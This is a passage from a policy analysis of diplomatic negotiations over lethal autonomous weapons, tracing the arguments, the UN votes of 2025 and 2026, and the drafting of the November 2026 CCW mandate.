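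The ICRC answers that some new rules should go beyond existing law. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a weapon programmed that morning could strike it in the afternoon, when it is carrying civilians again. A tank is far less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would reduce mistakes but rule out some lawful attacks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a policy question, so showing that existing law applies does not settle it.

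### Whether precision would spare civilians

In September 2026 Russia repeated a version of its argument that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The argument works against a total ban even if only some systems turn out to be more precise. It is a weak objection to Austria's conditions, which would let an army use an accurate, predictable weapon. The main conflict is over weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also expects anti-personnel systems to spread to police forces and armed groups, where accuracy in a battlefield test is no reassurance. A supporter of precision could reply that software may learn to recognise surrender, which would weaken the objection about violations in combat but would not address the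 weapons' spread.

Both sides need evidence about how the weapons perform. The United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) reports that on 2 September Mexico asked for tests that reproduce the unpredictability of real combat, and welcomed language on predictability, explainability and traceability. The final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but it no longer mentions those three qualities. Governments that defend the weapons as precise have a particular interest in restoring them, because they cannot show that a weapon spares civilians without showing that it is reliable.

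### The landmine model

Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but an army can give up mines by destroying its stockpile, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a gun, a drone, a submarine or a missile, often alongside a manual mode. Campaigners could also stigmatise the weapon by pointing to the people mines had maimed, which is harder to do with a function that also defends ships' crews from missiles.

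The objection is strong against a ban on all autonomy in weapons, but much weaker against a ban on weapons that people set off by being near them. The ICRC proposed prohibiting systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A sentry gun that fires at any human figure is set off by its victim, as a mine is, and this was the feature that mattered to the campaign against mines. The prohibition would not cover the ship's gun or the radar-hunting munition, and it gives a definite meaning to Austria's vague clause on human dignity.

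Autonomous weapons still differ from anti-personnel mines in their military stakes, because some armies see autonomy as useful across their whole arsenal, which was never true of mines. Bangladesh told the GGE that arms control is "rarely an act of goodwill" and that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them. Bangladesh meant this as a reason to negotiate quickly, but it is equally a reason to expect those armies to resist.

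### Definitions that leave a way out

Critics also argue that states define autonomous weapons just narrowly enough to exclude their own. The drafting record gives this some support. A test of design purpose, an explicit requirement of lethal force and a broad exclusion for groups of targets would each have reduced the range of weapons the text covered. South Africa's proposal to cover only systems that can "positively identify" a target had a humanitarian aim, but it would have had a similar effect, because weapons too crude to identify anything reliably might not have qualified.

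Advocates of a ban do not share one definition either. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* defines the weapons by their ability to select targets unknown at the time of deployment. That test is reasonable for a munition, but for a ship's gun the result depends on whether "deployment" means installing the gun, switching it on or detecting a missile.

The problem affects any treaty, including Austria's, but it is more serious for a total ban, because the definition alone determines whether a weapon is legal. In a two-tier treaty it determines only whether conditions apply, so a government has less to lose from a broad definition. Ireland argued that looking for a watertight definition before negotiations was futile. The agreed text follows this advice by remaining open to later understandings, and the December draft expressly allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". This openness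 helped produce agreement in September, but it also allows states with air-defence guns to raise the issue again.

Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the GGE would probably fail to agree, with the definition of the weapons and human control as key disputes. The GGE did agree, so the definition was not an absolute barrier. Liu's warning that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026 has been more accurate. The Review Conference in November agreed to more talks but left open whether the result will bind states.

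### Software and absent powers

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would learn little from looking at a loitering munition, because the version that waits for a human decision can have the same airframe, sensor and warhead as the version that attacks alone. An army could also load the autonomous mode after an inspection. Even with access to the code, inspectors might struggle to predict how a trained model will behave over a battlefield, and governments are unlikely to give them that access. Türkiye put on record that the GGE's report does not require states to share source code or training data, and the December draft made even exchanges about legal reviews voluntary.

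This objection is at least as serious for the two-tier approach as for a ban. The crew can change a limit of thirty minutes or five square kilometres before each flight, whereas a ban on a whole class of weapons might at least have visible effects on factories and training. Supporters can reply that much of humanitarian law works without inspections. Nobody checks in advance whether a gunner will spare a hospital, and investigators examine the attack afterwards. For autonomous weapons, such investigations depend on records of what the system detected and why it fired, so dropping "traceability" from the report was a greater loss than the technical term suggests.

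The last criticism is that a treaty without Russia, the United States and other major developers would bind mainly the states least likely to build the weapons. This applies to both a ban and a two-tier treaty, and the GGE's record does not disprove it. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March 2026, thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. But if cheap autonomous weapons reach many countries, as Kmentt expects, a treaty among buyers could restrict part of the market and set expectations for everyone else. Rules on transfers would be among the most useful provisions of such a treaty, but the paragraph on them was cut from the agreed text two days before the talks ended. Armenia asked that future work take up the issue again, including the risk that such weapons are diverted to other users.

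## 2025 and 2026: the United States turns against the campaign, and Geneva postpones a decision

The General Assembly held two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Russia had predicted that they would add nothing, and that November it told the First Committee that it saw "no added value" in them. Its delegate complained that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Low participation would be a more serious flaw than repetition, because the meeting was held partly for countries that cannot follow the Geneva talks, and positions that are familiar in Geneva may be new to them.

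Russia made this complaint while opposing a different resolution, a Dutch and South Korean proposal for three days of informal exchanges on military artificial intelligence. The exchanges would take place in Geneva, so Russia was not objecting only to meetings in New York. It said the proposal left unclear how observers would take part, what status the final report would have and how participants would approve it. It preferred the UN Disarmament Commission, which could discuss the subject at no extra cost. Later the same day, the United States described that commission as "stuck in a state of paralysis", with only two agreed outcomes in 26 years. Like the GGE, the commission works by consensus, so Russia could block any result it disliked.

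### What the 2025 resolution conceded

The draft resolution from Austria and its co-sponsors encouraged "further exchanges" without specifying a forum and kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it did not request a second round of consultations. Otherwise it supported the process in Geneva, stressing the need to deal with autonomous weapons within the CCW and to persuade more states to join that convention. It also called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations".

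This conceded most of the opponents' argument about forum. New York would keep an annual debate and a vote, while the drafting stayed in Geneva. But the sponsors did not say that the future negotiations had to take place in the CCW. They also asked for more on substance by calling for negotiations, which neither earlier resolution had done.

The sponsors made two smaller concessions just before the vote, when the committee's secretary read out corrections to the preamble. One correction removed international criminal law from the list of bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons. The other changed a warning about "regional and international stability" to one about international peace and security. India had objected to both points in earlier years. It now voted yes and abstained on only one paragraph, because it still mentioned human rights law. The corrections probably explain India's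 vote better than any change in its view of a treaty.

The committee adopted the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly did so on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) records separate committee votes on eleven paragraphs. The call to complete the elements with a view to negotiations drew the most opposition, with 5 votes against and 13 abstentions. Only one state voted against the paragraph recalling the New York consultations, although 15 abstained. A year earlier, the paragraph that set up those consultations had been the least popular. Opponents were now more concerned about where the Geneva talks might lead than about rival talks in New York.

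### Russia, Israel and the United States vote no

Russia repeated its usual arguments and added a new one, accusing the sponsors of copying only the parts of the GGE's mandate that suited them. It saw the reference to negotiations as an attempt to decide the group's result in advance and revise its mandate.

The resolution's wording gives this objection some support. The CCW parties had told the GGE to formulate elements "by consensus" and "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument. The resolution referred to the mandate but repeated neither condition. But governments negotiate political declarations as well as treaties, so the word "negotiations" did not settle whether the result would be binding. The Assembly also cannot rewrite the CCW parties' mandate, though it can put pressure on them, which Austria openly intends and Russia complained about.

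Israel abstained in 2023, objecting mainly to the resolution's terminology. In 2025 it voted no for much the same reason as Russia. It said the text implied that the GGE's work would lead to discussions on a legal framework, which was "clearly not the mandate of the current group".

The United States had voted for both earlier resolutions, but this time it was one of the five states that voted no. It gave no reason when delegations explained their votes that afternoon. A much-quoted American warning about a "global governance regime" concerned the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military artificial intelligence, so it is only indirect evidence of what the United States disliked in Austria's text.

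American remarks on other drafts that day were mostly about cost and efficiency. For example, the delegate opposed a special session of the Assembly on disarmament because "additional expensive meetings without tangible results" would not help. These concerns do not explain the vote on autonomous weapons very well, since Austria's resolution did not order any meetings. The argument about which forum should handle the issue does not explain it very well either, because the 2025 text gave the CCW a larger role than the 2024 text, which the United States had supported.

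The call for future negotiations is a more likely reason. In 2023 the United States had already said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, but it could still vote for a resolution that requested only a report. If this is right, American policy on a treaty changed less than one might infer from the vote. But the administration changed in January 2025, and the new one was less willing to support a UN text while recording its reservations separately.

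### Support with conditions

The United Kingdom spoke for 15 states: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Türkiye and itself. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), they thanked Austria for its constructive engagement and welcomed the call on the GGE to complete its work. They also said that any negotiations had to take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome".

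Like Russia, the group preferred Geneva and was concerned about prejudging the result. But while Russia found the text unacceptable because it mentioned negotiations, the 15 could accept negotiations if they were held in the CCW and could still end in a non-binding result. Five of them had switched from voting yes to abstaining in 2024, when the resolution created the New York talks. Leaving out a second round of those talks evidently made the campaign easier for some of its Western critics to accept, although the statement does not show how each of the 15 meant to vote.

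The group also answered Austria's point about countries outside the CCW by inviting them to join the convention or attend the GGE as observers. This would let more countries attend, but it would not help those that cannot afford to send experts to Geneva, and it would not remove the veto. On the day of the vote, Austria said that another Geneva body, the Conference on Disarmament, "cannot be held hostage by consensus, interpreted as a veto".

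China and Iran abstained again. Both preferred the GGE and still objected to widening the subject beyond "lethal" weapons. China also repeated that it would support a binding instrument once states agree on a definition of the weapons, so not every state that declined to vote yes rejected a treaty.

In October 2026, after the GGE had agreed on its elements, states voted in New York again. This time 163 voted in favour, seven more than in the committee a year earlier (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Every resolution since 2023 had won more than 150 votes, but that majority had no formal effect at the Review Conference in Geneva the following month.

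### The Review Conference opens with a dispute over observers

The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November, according to News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* (2026). Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Russia had used the same issue to disrupt the CCW parties' meeting two years earlier. It had also told the First Committee in 2025 that letting campaigners, academics and companies discuss autonomous weapons on an equal footing with states was counterproductive.

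The conference had five days to reach consensus, which left little time for procedure. Delegates then negotiated the mandate behind closed doors, so most of what the public knows about the drafting comes from people who spoke to them. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which advocates for international law, and he favours a treaty. His record of how the texts changed is specific enough to be useful even to readers who disagree with his verdict on them.

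### The proposals

Governments came with very different ideas of what should happen next:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. About a dozen states supported this deadline.
- Peru proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, and a clear majority backed this route early in the week.
- Britain, France and Germany looked for a position between Peru's and that of the United States.
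- The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding result.

Russia resisted negotiations of any kind. Before the conference opened, Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) listed India, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of binding rules. India's position was consistent with its yes vote in New York a year earlier, because that text pointed to the CCW, where India could still refuse a treaty.

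By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW decides by consensus, so the supporters had to bargain. Under the two-thirds rule that the political scientist Elvira Rosert has recommended, 86 votes would have been enough to open negotiations, even if all 128 CCW parties had voted. The supporters could probably have reached that figure even if a dozen of the 98 were not parties.

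### How the text changed

The table follows the drafts in Løvold's account.

| Time | What states would do | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | Binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | "Protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | "Framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
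| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate prohibitions and restrictions | Instrument of undecided status |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate | Instrument of undecided status |

On Thursday evening the main parts of the majority's proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The bracketed parts covered both the content of the future rules and their legal form. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

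The "framework protocol" proposed on Friday afternoon kept this emphasis. It would have specified and codified humanitarian law, set out measures to implement it, and developed further rules "where appropriate". Løvold reports that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. The proposal was modest in substance, because states could have satisfied it by putting the elements agreed in September into treaty form, without prohibiting any weapon that humanitarian law now permits.

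The proposed protocol mostly repeated existing restrictions, so a government that objected only to new ones could have accepted it. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" at all. Other delegates suspected that he was claiming to have no authority to compromise as a bargaining tactic, so that everyone else would have to make concessions. The effect on the text would be the same whether or not they were right.

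During the night the majority gradually gave up on a protocol. It first accepted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. By 2:00 the supporters of a treaty had stopped insisting on a binding result but had kept the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by 3:30.

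The supporters had reason to keep conceding, because the GGE could not continue without a new mandate from the CCW parties, which required consensus. If such a conference fails, states that want a treaty lose their drafting group, while opponents of a treaty lose very little. The supporters could have refused the last draft and taken the talks to another forum, but they would have had to start without the states they most wanted to bind.

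### The mandate

The conference agreed to two years of work to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The group will meet in March and again in August and September 2027, and is due to finish by 2028. The mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between, and does not require it to contain prohibitions or restrictions.

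This mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The group now has to write the instrument itself and has a deadline. The United States did not get the five years it had proposed, or a decision that the result must be non-binding. But any state can still block agreement on the text, and adopting it as a protocol would require a further decision by consensus.

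The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. Its mandate, however, named a convention as the goal. In Geneva, losing the word "protocol" hurt the campaign more than losing "negotiate", because opponents can argue about legal form until the two years are over.

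### Rival readings and Austria's response

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported her view alongside those of campaigners. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were postponing the problem for another two years. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had joined Austria in proposing the one-year deadline, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

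Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted, and that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to go elsewhere. The first claim fits Russia better than the United States, given the shorter timetable and the possibility of a binding result. Whether the second is right depends partly on what those states hope to achieve. A treaty outside the CCW could contain real prohibitions by 2028, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out of it. Talks inside the CCW keep both countries involved but give each a veto.

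Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the issue. Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026) reported on 22 November that she said Austria had fought for a stronger mandate and would keep trying to regulate the weapons. She did not announce a move to another forum.

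On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of the Austrian parliament unanimously backed her with a resolution. It asks her to keep working, particularly at the UN, for a binding ban on weapons that lack human control over target selection and the use of force, and for a legal framework covering all other autonomous weapons. It also asks for a common position among EU states. This would help Austria, because the EU was divided in Geneva. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a treaty within a year, while France and Germany looked for a compromise.

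The Greens wanted Austria to go further and pass a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and attack people. According to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party said the coalition agreed with the Greens on practically all the main demands, but had reservations about Austria adopting a ban on its own. David Stögmüller of the Greens countered that Austria needed a national ban to be credible abroad. He said the only resistance came from one section of the defence ministry.
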